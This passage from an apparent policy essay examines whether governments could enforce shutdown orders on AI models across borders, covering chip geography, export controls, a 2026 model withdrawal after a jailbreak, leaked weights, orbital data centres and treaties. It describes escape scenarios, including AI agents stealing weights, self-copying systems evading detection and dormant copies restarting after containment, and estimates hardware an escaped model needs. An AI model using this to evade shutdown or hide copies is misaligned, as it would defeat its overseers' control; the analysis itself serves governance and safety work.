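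These objections are weaker when the order itself is contested. If one country banned a model for criticising its government, or for competing too well with a domestic company, other countries might see nothing wrong with hosting it, and the host could keep its reputation and trade. That is how the Tibetan website came to be hosted in Arkansas, where American free-speech law was enough to protect it. The best haven for such a model may be a large country that doesn't present itself as one.

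Nussbaum answers the objection about danger by arguing that not everyone who runs a model will have much to lose. He accepts that the most capable systems belong to large firms with reputations to protect, but expects models to become smaller and spread to less careful organisations. That would make AI harder to control, but it would also make havens less important, because an organisation that can run a model on a few machines in a rented office doesn't need a sympathetic president. His imaginary firm is also more vulnerable than money launderers are. However many countries its paperwork passes through, Brazil alone can stop the model by closing the data centre, unless the firm has rented another elsewhere.

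## Where AI can run, and who controls the hardware

Nussbaum's imaginary misinformation firm rents its computers in Brazil, the only South American country where any of the nine large cloud companies in one survey rented out AI chips. Few countries have many of these chips, so a large AI system escaping a shutdown order would have few places to run.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The survey, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), by researchers linked to the University of Oxford, covers how much AI compute a country has on its territory, where the companies that own the data centres come from, and who makes the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the researchers counted 225 "cloud regions", or clusters of large linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions, China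 22 and the European Union 27. Nine of the countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them.

The count makes AI compute look more evenly spread than it is. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which describes the same method, notes that the method records which types of chip each location has but not how many. A region with a thousand chips therefore counts the same as one with a hundred thousand.

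Estimates of how much compute each country has are much more lopsided. The research group Epoch AI used customs records to trace where chips went. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. In May 2025, Epoch AI had put the US share of large chip clusters at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. The methods differ, so China's share may not have fallen. Europe controls less than 5 percent of AI infrastructure, according to the German economist Clemens Fuest, cited in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

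Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, excluding smuggled chips.

American companies also run many data centres abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) uses public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, which made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects reported to involve AI, their share of the value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, probably an underestimate because China publishes little about its data centres. The figures are rough because the study stopped collecting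 data in 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value.

If Oracle ran the Argentine data centre hosting a model, an American court could order Oracle to stop hosting it, even if Argentina had promised to protect it. A model would be safest in a country whose own companies run data centres. Among the countries in the Oxford survey, only the United States, China and a few in Europe had such data centres, but the survey covered only nine cloud companies, so it missed smaller local ones.

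Even those European countries mostly buy American chips, so the US government can block future shipments. But it has no general way to switch off chips already installed, and a system running on them might last for years before breakdowns and a lack of spare parts became a serious problem.

### How much hardware one model needs

National shares of AI hardware are a poor guide to whether a single system could survive, because one copy of a model needs so little of the total. A model with one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, is about that size.

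A 1,000-gigabyte file fits on one ordinary disk. Sending it abroad over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours.

Running the model takes more, because the chips need to hold the weights in their own fast memory. A common type of server has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each, for a total of 1,128 gigabytes. The model barely fits, leaving 128 gigabytes for everything else, including the stored state of each conversation. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter would free another 500 gigabytes but would usually reduce quality somewhat.

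Suppose each conversation needs 2.5 gigabytes of memory. An eight-chip server could then handle about fifty at once while drawing roughly 10 kilowatts, which a small office building could supply. A service with ten million users, 2 percent of them active at the same moment, would have to handle 200,000 conversations at once. That would take 4,000 servers with 32,000 chips, drawing 40 megawatts before cooling. Real services use memory more efficiently, but they would still need thousands of chips and a building too large to hide.

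Training a successor is harder still. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion parameters active at a time, so its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The eight-chip server would need about thirty years to do that many with its chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed. A thousand chips could do it in three months. The result would only match a model from 2025, and catching up with the leading models of late 2026 would take far more computation.

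| What the system does | Chips needed on these assumptions |
|---|---|
| Stays in storage | None |
| Holds 50 conversations at once | 8 |
| Runs 1,200 agents at once | 192 |
| Holds 200,000 conversations at once | 32,000 |
| Repeats Kimi K2's final training run in three months | 1,000 |

About 1,200 agents were on the message board in the Hugging Face incident, and 24 servers with a total of 192 Nvidia H200 chips could run that many. The world's stock of AI chips passed the equivalent of 15 million Nvidia H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, though it has more memory, so the 192 chips equal a little over 0.001% of that stock.

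Control over compute is far better at limiting an AI system's scale than at stopping it from running at all. If the state ordering a shutdown had influence over most of the world's large data centres, it could stop a fugitive model from serving a mass market, earning much money or training a better version of itself. It could do little about a copy running on one server in a rented office. How much that matters depends on why the state wanted the model stopped. A model that manipulates voters needs millions of conversations to do much damage, but a model that can design a pathogen might do serious damage in a single conversation.

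Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* puts more weight on AI's mobility. It argues that as AI does more of the work, more of a company's labour will be able to "hop between datacentres", and companies will have more choice about which country's rules they follow. That seems right for a small operation, but a large one can move only to a data centre with thousands of free chips, and most of those are in the United States or belong to American companies. The article itself predicts that the supply of compute will influence where companies go.

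### Controls on chips and on the people who rent them

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip sales to most other countries and put the weights of some closed models under export control. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May. It later cleared Nvidia's powerful H200 chip for sale to a limited number of Chinese firms, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

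These controls have kept China well behind in AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is the country most likely to ignore an American order, but this gap limits how much compute it could provide to a model evading shutdown.

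The controls are much worse at stopping small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Some may have come through Malaysia, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from there in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. A determined host could get hold of eight chips if hundreds of thousands can get past the industry's most important export control.

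Members of Congress responded to the smuggling by introducing the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and would require sellers to report chips found where they should not be. One method is to time a chip's response to a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a challenge, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. Repeating the test from servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

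A location check would help to find smuggled chips but not an escaped model, because it reveals only where a chip is. Legally exported chips in Dublin would pass every check even if they were running a copy of the model. An owner could also disconnect a chip, though doing so might look suspicious. To stop a model through its hardware, a government would need chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed, which is a much bigger demand. Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches into its chips, and foreign buyers would have an obvious reason to buy other chips.

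Governments could also regulate who rents chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that cloud companies check customers' identities as banks do, on the grounds that most AI developers can't afford their own data centres and that most cloud companies are American and so subject to American rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have finalised the rule.

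Identity checks might stop an AI system acting alone, since the models in the RepliBench tests struggled to get past them. They would be less effective against a system with human help, because a sympathiser with a passport and a credit card could rent a server for it. A scheme designed to catch the developers of the most advanced models would probably not flag a customer renting only eight chips.

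American export law has also had a gap for remote use of chips. In 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance saying that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers make with it (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore often rent one abroad. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close the gap, but the bill was still pending at the end of June.

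China has also begun to build export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but it doesn't cover offering the model to foreigners through a website or an app. A Chinese developer might need a licence to put such a model in a Malaysian data centre, but could serve Malaysian customers from Shanghai without one. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

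Both countries' export controls could make it a crime to move a model out of reach, though neither country designed them to enforce shutdowns. In the United States, a wilful violation of export controls carries up to twenty years in prison, twice the maximum for stealing trade secrets. An engineer who took a controlled model's weights abroad would risk that sentence even if she lawfully owned them.

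### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a model itself for the first time. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users'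 nationality in real time. Both models were offline worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Anthropic's other models were unaffected.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic replied that the findings were minor. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including much weaker ones and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which an American export order against Anthropic did not restrict.

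The letter's legal basis was unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The regulation lets the Bureau of Industry and Security send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

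Neither ground obviously justified the letter's order. The military-intelligence rule concerns listed countries, but the order also applied to Canadians and Danes. It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or source code, and that the Bureau had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could respond that someone who asks a model enough questions can train a copy on its answers, which is called distillation. But the same regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

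Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The government's legal case would therefore have been strongest against someone trying to move the model abroad and weakest against an ordinary customer in Toronto. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left that question unresolved.

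Allied governments were angry but could do little about it. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, DW reports. The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, were meeting in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron warned that France would not buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". He also talked to the other leaders and to AI companies about a scheme to give trusted partners access. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed over-reliance on one supplier and told countries to "build out and diversify". More than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts also asked Washington to lift the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

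The dispute ended with a deal. In a second letter on 26 June, the government allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic also promised to give the government broader early access to its most capable new models, staff to help test them and some of its compute for research. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. In July the head of the Bureau told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had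 needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

The ordering state sent one letter, on contested legal grounds, and within hours Anthropic had cut off customers in every country from a model it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No foreign court or police force had to help. It made no difference whether a customer's request would have gone to a data centre in Virginia or Frankfurt, because Anthropic controlled the service from San Francisco and had too much to lose there by refusing.

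The order was also fairly easy to obey. Anthropic did not have to delete the model, Americans inside the company could keep using it, and the company expected to get its product back. An order to destroy the weights would have given Anthropic much more reason to fight in court. The letter also would not have stopped a foreign government or a thief from running a copy they already had. Britain had no weights to run, so it could only ask for an exemption. A government with both the weights and its own chips could have ignored the letter.

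The withdrawal may have made such independence more likely. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the letter, called for more European digital autonomy. If Europe spends the next decade building data centres that American companies don't run, a future American order will apply to less of Europe's computing. Building them would be very expensive, and for now most of the chips would still be American designs.

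### Models that anyone can download

An order to a developer has much less effect once a model's weights are public. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate how far open-weight models trailed the best closed models available to the public. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

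If that gap holds, a government that takes a closed model off the market because of what it can do gains about three months before people can download something comparable. That delay may be useful. Anthropic needed only eighteen days after the Fable 5 letter to build and deploy its new filter, and three months would give hospitals and banks a chance to fix many of the flaws a new model could find. But a permanent withdrawal would soon stop protecting anyone unless other developers, including Chinese ones, also held back comparable models.

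Benchmarks may understate the lead of the closed models, since developers can tune a model to score high on well-known tests. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, like the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An order to the developer could remain effective for longer with those models.

The gap matters differently to someone who wants to save a particular system. The users who mourned GPT-4o already had a more capable replacement and did not want it. A rival model with the same test scores would not satisfy them, or anyone who thinks a system has rights of its own. A customer who only wants the work done can switch, as can a host state that wants help with military planning. As open-weight models improve, fewer governments will have a practical reason to quarrel with Washington over one closed model.

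China's proposed export controls would not close this route, because they exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers. R Street argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of chips with serial numbers. This is right about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, but it goes a little too far as a general rule, since Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint in June.

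### Data centres in orbit

Police can't reach a satellite, so it may seem an ideal place for an AI system to avoid being shut down. In November 2025 the American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres. Starcloud's single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a large model. The trillion-parameter model would need at least thirteen such chips.

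National law also applies in space. No country can claim territory there, but under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it. The rule resembles the one for ships on the high seas. If the United States registered a satellite, an American court could order its operator to shut down a model on board, as it could for one in a Virginia data centre. Article VI also makes states responsible for their companies' activities in space and requires them to authorise and supervise those activities.

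A flag of convenience is harder to get for a satellite than for a ship. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a "launching state" can register a satellite, meaning a state that launches it, arranges the launch or provides the territory or facility. A small country could qualify by arranging a launch on another country's rocket, but it would then share liability for any damage the satellite caused. The country that supplied the rocket could also refuse to launch the satellite. The US government, for example, reviews payloads before they go up on American rockets.

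The haven would have the legal power to shut down a model on such a satellite, and the ordering state would not. The ordering state could not lawfully destroy the satellite just because it objected to the software, but it could act against what the satellite needed on the ground, including the operator's staff, its money and the stations that send commands. To do anything useful, the satellite needs a ground station or a link through other satellites, and each of those has an owner in some country. Failed chips are also hard to replace in orbit, so a model running there would need a new satellite every few years and a government's permission for each launch.

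## Which shutdown orders would fail

Suppose a company in Country A has trained a large closed model and sells access to it. Country A's regulator finds that the model is very good at writing software that breaks into banks, and orders the company to stop every running copy at once and then destroy the weights. Real disputes give some idea of what would happen next. The outcome depends mostly on who has the weights when the order arrives.

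### The developer runs the model at home and obeys

In the simplest case, only the developer has to act, and Country A can use any order its own law provides. Anthropic cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours in June 2026, even though, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Deletion would take longer. The FTC, for example, gave Everalbum ninety days to complete it.

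Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful systems run across many computers. Running on many computers matters much less when one company controls the service on all of them.

Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it responded to the June letter by suspending the models for Americans too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality. If developers build these controls, the next such letter might leave a model running for every American customer.

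Country A's order covers all users, so the suspension would succeed. The deletion probably would too if the company is honest, but nobody could prove that every copy was gone. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains that ordinary training produces many copies, because developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save intermediate versions. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might extract the weights from the hardware, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international halt to dangerous AI development, so he has a reason to stress how hard deletion is, but his description of training is uncontroversial.

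### The company moved abroad before the order

Suppose the company had moved its staff, servers and weights to Country B a year before Country A ordered the shutdown, with any export licence it needed. The order would work only if the company chose to obey or Country B forced it to. Courts in B would probably not enforce a foreign regulator's order, so Country A could only impose fines, which it might be unable to collect, and block what it could at home.

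In January 2025, the companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante (2025) found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but that people who had already installed it could keep using it and the website still worked. Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek* contrasts this with 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy while it dealt with the same regulator's concerns.

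The Italian order covered only users in Italy. An order to stop DeepSeek everywhere would have had even less effect, because the company's staff were in China and it had published the weights of its best-known model.

Regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria found that Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, had no legal basis for handling Europeans' biometric data. They ordered the company to delete the data, but it ignored the orders, according to the investigative outlet Solomon (2025). CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* adds that the company has not paid its EU fines and did not contest most of the decisions.

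Clearview appealed in Britain, where the data regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A Court of Appeal hearing on whether British law applied was scheduled for 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the fine. In *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Burt (2026) reports that the company argues its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that having to delete data could end its business. That suggests Clearview thinks a British order could harm it, though a company in court has good reason to exaggerate.

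Clearview also relies on the fact that its customers are foreign police forces. The campaign group Privacy International replies that this does not exempt it from British data law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). If Clearview won on this point, an AI company abroad might gain some protection just by selling its model to the local police.

DeepSeek and Clearview are the nearest comparisons, although neither moved abroad to avoid an order, and the Clearview orders concerned photographs and face data, not a model's weights. Both companies had their managers and machines outside the regulator's territory, which suggests that the imagined company would be vulnerable if either remained in Country A. For example, if its chief executive had stayed there and could still log in to the servers in Country B, a court in A could order her to shut them down.

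### An unauthorised copy runs on rented servers

In this case the developer obeyed the order, but someone had already stolen the weights and is running a copy in a rented data centre in Country B. The thief could be a person or, hypothetically, an AI agent. Somebody has to find the copy before anyone can act against it.

Once the copy is running in Country B, the quickest remedy is for the cloud company to close the account. It can probably do this within hours and without a treaty, because a customer running stolen software has almost certainly broken its contract. If the company refuses, Country A can ask Country B for legal assistance, provided there is a crime to investigate. The European Commission's *E-evidence* puts the average time for that procedure at ten months. A one-terabyte copy can move over an ordinary fast connection in a little over two hours, so in ten months it could in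 principle change countries more than 3,000 times.

The European Union has made part of the process much faster for its members. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to demand data directly from a service provider in another. The provider must normally answer within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The rules cover some cloud services but do not bind Denmark, according to CADE Project's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules*. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) notes significant gaps in how the Netherlands and many other member states have implemented the rules.

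These orders could reveal who rented the server, which would help a great deal, but they would not shut it down. A related order in the same package requires a provider to preserve data, so an investigator who used it on the weights would prevent the deletion that Country A wanted.

### The weights are public

If someone posts the weights online, shutting down the model requires everyone who downloads them to act. Country A can make it a crime to keep or run the model, but only within its borders. The owner can also send copyright notices to websites that host the file.

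In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if only a limited group had them, though it would be extremely hard to check that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of strangers have the file, there is no clear point at which the work of removing copies is finished.

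Both parts of the order fail here. The developer's own service stops, and an unknown number of small ones continue.

### A foreign government runs the model

If Country B's government has the weights and its own chips, no court in Country A can make it do anything. Country A would need B's agreement, and probably a treaty if it wanted the agreement to last.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a treaty of roughly this kind, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Most of it aims to stop dangerous models from being built, which is easier than getting a government to give one up. Barnett cites the START nuclear treaties as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. But the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in 1982 and signed the first treaty only in 1991. Inspectors can also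 count missiles far more reliably than copies of a file, so Country B could sign, delete the model in front of inspectors and keep a copy on a disk.

| Where the model is | Who must act | Main legal tool | Time in comparable cases | What is left running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an obedient developer at home | The developer | Direct order | Hours to suspend, ninety days to delete | Nothing, unless someone kept a hidden copy |
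| With a company that moved abroad | The company or the host state | Fines and blocking at home | Over four years for Clearview in Britain | The whole service abroad, and often part of it at home |
| On rented servers abroad, without permission | Whoever finds it, then the cloud company or the host's police | Closing the account, or legal assistance | Hours with the cloud company's help, about ten months without | Copies that moved or that nobody found |
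| In public circulation | Everyone with a copy | Copyright notices and national bans | No end point | An unknown number of small copies |
| With a foreign government | That government | Agreement between states | Nine years for the first START treaty | Whatever the government chooses to run |

### The odds of deleting every copy

Deletion requires the authorities to find and destroy every copy. If each copy has an independent probability p of being found and destroyed, the chance that all n copies are gone is pⁿ, which falls quickly as n rises.

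If the authorities have a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 20 copies, their chance of destroying all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Raising the chance for each copy to 99 percent improves this to 0.82. But with 100 copies, 99 percent gives only 0.37, which is close to the first result because one copy survives on average in both cases. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100, the authorities would need about a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each one. With 10,000 downloaded copies, even 99.9 percent would give them about one chance in 22,000 of destroying them all.

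Real copies are not independent, which can help the authorities. If all 100 copies were in a single cloud account and investigators had a 99 percent chance of finding it, they would have a 99 percent chance of getting every copy. Copies that share an operator, a password or a payment card also tend to be found together. For a given average p, such links raise the chance of complete deletion above pⁿ.

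Other links between copies make a successful shutdown less likely. The first raid warns everyone else who has a copy, and they can hide theirs better or make more, so the chance of finding each copy (p) falls and the number of copies (n) rises. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that if systems could copy themselves without human help, the copies best at evading detection would outlast and replace the others. That remains hypothetical, but if it happened, the remaining copies would become harder to find each year.

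Some copies are also better hidden than others, which would matter even if the copies' fates were independent. If the authorities had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 copies, they would have a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Suppose instead that they have a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 99 copies on well-known cloud services, but only a 10 percent chance of destroying the last, which is on a disk in an engineer's attic. The average is still about 99 percent, but the chance of destroying all 100 falls to 9 percent. The authorities may not notice the difference, because they can judge their success rate only from the copies they know about, which are easier to destroy.

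The simple formula therefore probably understates the chance of a successful shutdown when one thief has one cloud account, and overstates it when the weights are public. The authorities would not know n in either case.

### When a few surviving copies matter

Country A might settle for ending large-scale use of the model. If one copy out of 100 survives, deletion has failed, but large-scale use could still end. On one eight-chip server, the surviving copy could hold perhaps fifty conversations at once, compared with 200,000 for a mass-market service.

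Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes a similar distinction for catastrophes in which an AI system escapes human control. The first step is containment, which means cutting the system off from the data centres, networks and power it needs to operate freely. The system may survive this, and Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile one could leave dormant copies that restart when the authorities relax their restrictions. The authorities must therefore remove the threat before lifting the restrictions. If they can't find the dormant copies, they may have to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. Nobody has tested this plan on a real incident of that size.

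Country A could probably ignore small surviving copies of a model that is dangerous only at scale. But the imagined model writes software for robbing banks, and a criminal gang needs only one copy. Ending the public service would help by stopping amateurs, but the gang might be the larger danger.

Barnett has a similar worry about models that can do AI research, since a small copy might help its operators build a more dangerous successor. The limits on small operators also weaken with time. He cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that takes 1,000 chips today would take about 37 of the same chips in three years. A copy that looks harmless when Country A closes its investigation could do harm later if its operators keep up with the new methods.

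### Gaps in the law and gaps in detection

A shutdown order can fail because another country's law protects the system, or because the authorities don't know where the copies are. Only the first is jurisdictional arbitrage. The two can be distinguished by asking whether the order would succeed if every country had the same law and enforced every other country's shutdown orders. If it would, the problem was legal. If it would still fail, but would succeed once the authorities knew where every copy was, the problem was detection.

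The company that moved abroad is a clear case of arbitrage, because its location is known and Country A still can't stop it. The law also protects the foreign government's model even if its location is known, but that government doesn't need to choose a favourable jurisdiction because it already has its own. Public weights are mostly a detection problem, since someone in Country A can illegally keep a copy on a disk without help from any foreign state. The hidden leftovers of a compliant developer's training run are also mostly a detection problem.

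The stolen copy on rented servers involves both concealment and a gap in the law. Country B's law is irrelevant until somebody finds the copy. After that, the ten months of waiting for legal assistance are the gap, and a thief who chose Country B because it answers such requests slowly was practising arbitrage.

The law can also make a copy harder to find. Country B might let cloud companies rent out chips without asking customers' names, or forbid them to identify customers to foreign investigators. An operator who went there for this secrecy would be choosing a jurisdiction as deliberately as one who went there for a right not to be deleted. Smuggled chips, by contrast, may leave no formal records, as Barnett points out, so even a government that wanted to help might not know it had them.

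## What states can do when a host state refuses

Better detection would not help Country A if Country B knows where the model is and declines to stop it. Country A could have given the company a reason to stay in A, or signed a treaty that obliges B to act. It could also penalize B for refusing or, as a last resort, disable the servers without B's permission.

### Offering AI-run companies a legal home

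The mildest response, which must come before any dispute, is to give AI-run businesses a supervised legal home. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, who are promoting Delaware's AI company, argue that a ban on such businesses would fail. Without a supervised home in the United States, they write, AI-run business "will migrate offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure beyond the reach of any court".

Shipping is a closer precedent for the new form of company than the earlier kinds of company it has been compared to, which were controversial at first and later became common. In the 1980s, so many Norwegian owners moved their ships to flags of convenience that the country's registered fleet collapsed. Norway responded in 1987 with a second register that let owners hire foreign crews at foreign wages, and much of the fleet came back within a few years. Denmark opened a similar register in 1988 and Germany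 did so in 1989. This is roughly the race to the laxest rules that people fear.

Norway won the ships back by dropping the rule their owners disliked. To win back an owner who had left to escape shutdown orders, Delaware would have to give up its power to shut systems down, so the owner's return would achieve very little. Delaware's argument is therefore much stronger when applied to ordinary AI businesses than to the ones a regulator most wants to stop.

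Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, two legal scholars and a computer scientist, model AI regulation as a game. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply, evade or leave the market. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more than compliance.

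A Delaware company form makes compliance less burdensome. That could persuade a business that wants a bank account and American customers, but it is unlikely to persuade an owner who would lose the whole model by complying.

The model also describes four possible global outcomes: countries might tolerate each other's different rules, harmonise them, follow one powerful regulator, or split into separate national markets. Tolerance can work well for consumer protection but works badly for shutdowns, because a single lax country with enough chips can keep the system running.

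Companies sometimes follow one powerful regulator everywhere, which is often called the Brussels effect. They adopt the strictest standard in every country because separate versions of a product would cost too much, as Apple did when the EU required USB-C chargers. The withdrawal of Fable 5 briefly had a similar effect, but a company that can tell which country its customers are in can obey a shutdown order in one and keep selling in the others.

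Lancieri and his co-authors expect "strategic fragmentation" rather than a simple race to the bottom. Countries would insist on their own rules where they care most and cooperate in small groups where they benefit. In *AI regulation*, the article behind the model, they present this as a trade-off, since differences between countries' rules invite arbitrage but strict national control fragments the market (Lancieri, 2025). They also warn that companies may capture the rules, which is a fair concern in Delaware, where Nay's company leads the industry side of the project.

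There is little sign so far that jurisdictions are racing to loosen their rules. Four American states have banned AI personhood, and Delaware's draft requires every applicant to be able to terminate its agent. Fear of such a race would look much better founded if Delaware dropped that requirement in order to compete with Argentina or another jurisdiction.

### A treaty on shutdown orders

Countries could also agree in advance to carry out each other's shutdown orders. The European arrest warrant, which EU countries began using in 2004, is the best precedent. When a judge in one member state issues a warrant, a judge in another must normally decide within 60 days of the arrest whether to surrender the person. Extradition between the same countries used to take about a year. Ministers no longer have a say in the decision, and for 32 categories of serious offence the court does not check whether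 the act is a crime in both countries.

A treaty on AI could borrow this design. The following terms are hypothetical:

- **Qualifying orders.** A court in the ordering state has approved the order and published as much of the evidence as it safely can. The grounds come from a short list, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on essential services, theft of the weights, or a system that its operator can no longer control. The ordering state has already stopped the model at home, for its own citizens and agencies as well as for foreigners.
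- **Suspension.** The host state suspends the model within 24 hours and preserves the weights and stored state.
- **Review.** A court in the host state hears the operator within 30 days. It can lift the suspension if the order falls outside the list, if the evidence is too weak, if the real motive is political or commercial, or if stopping the model would endanger people who depend on it.
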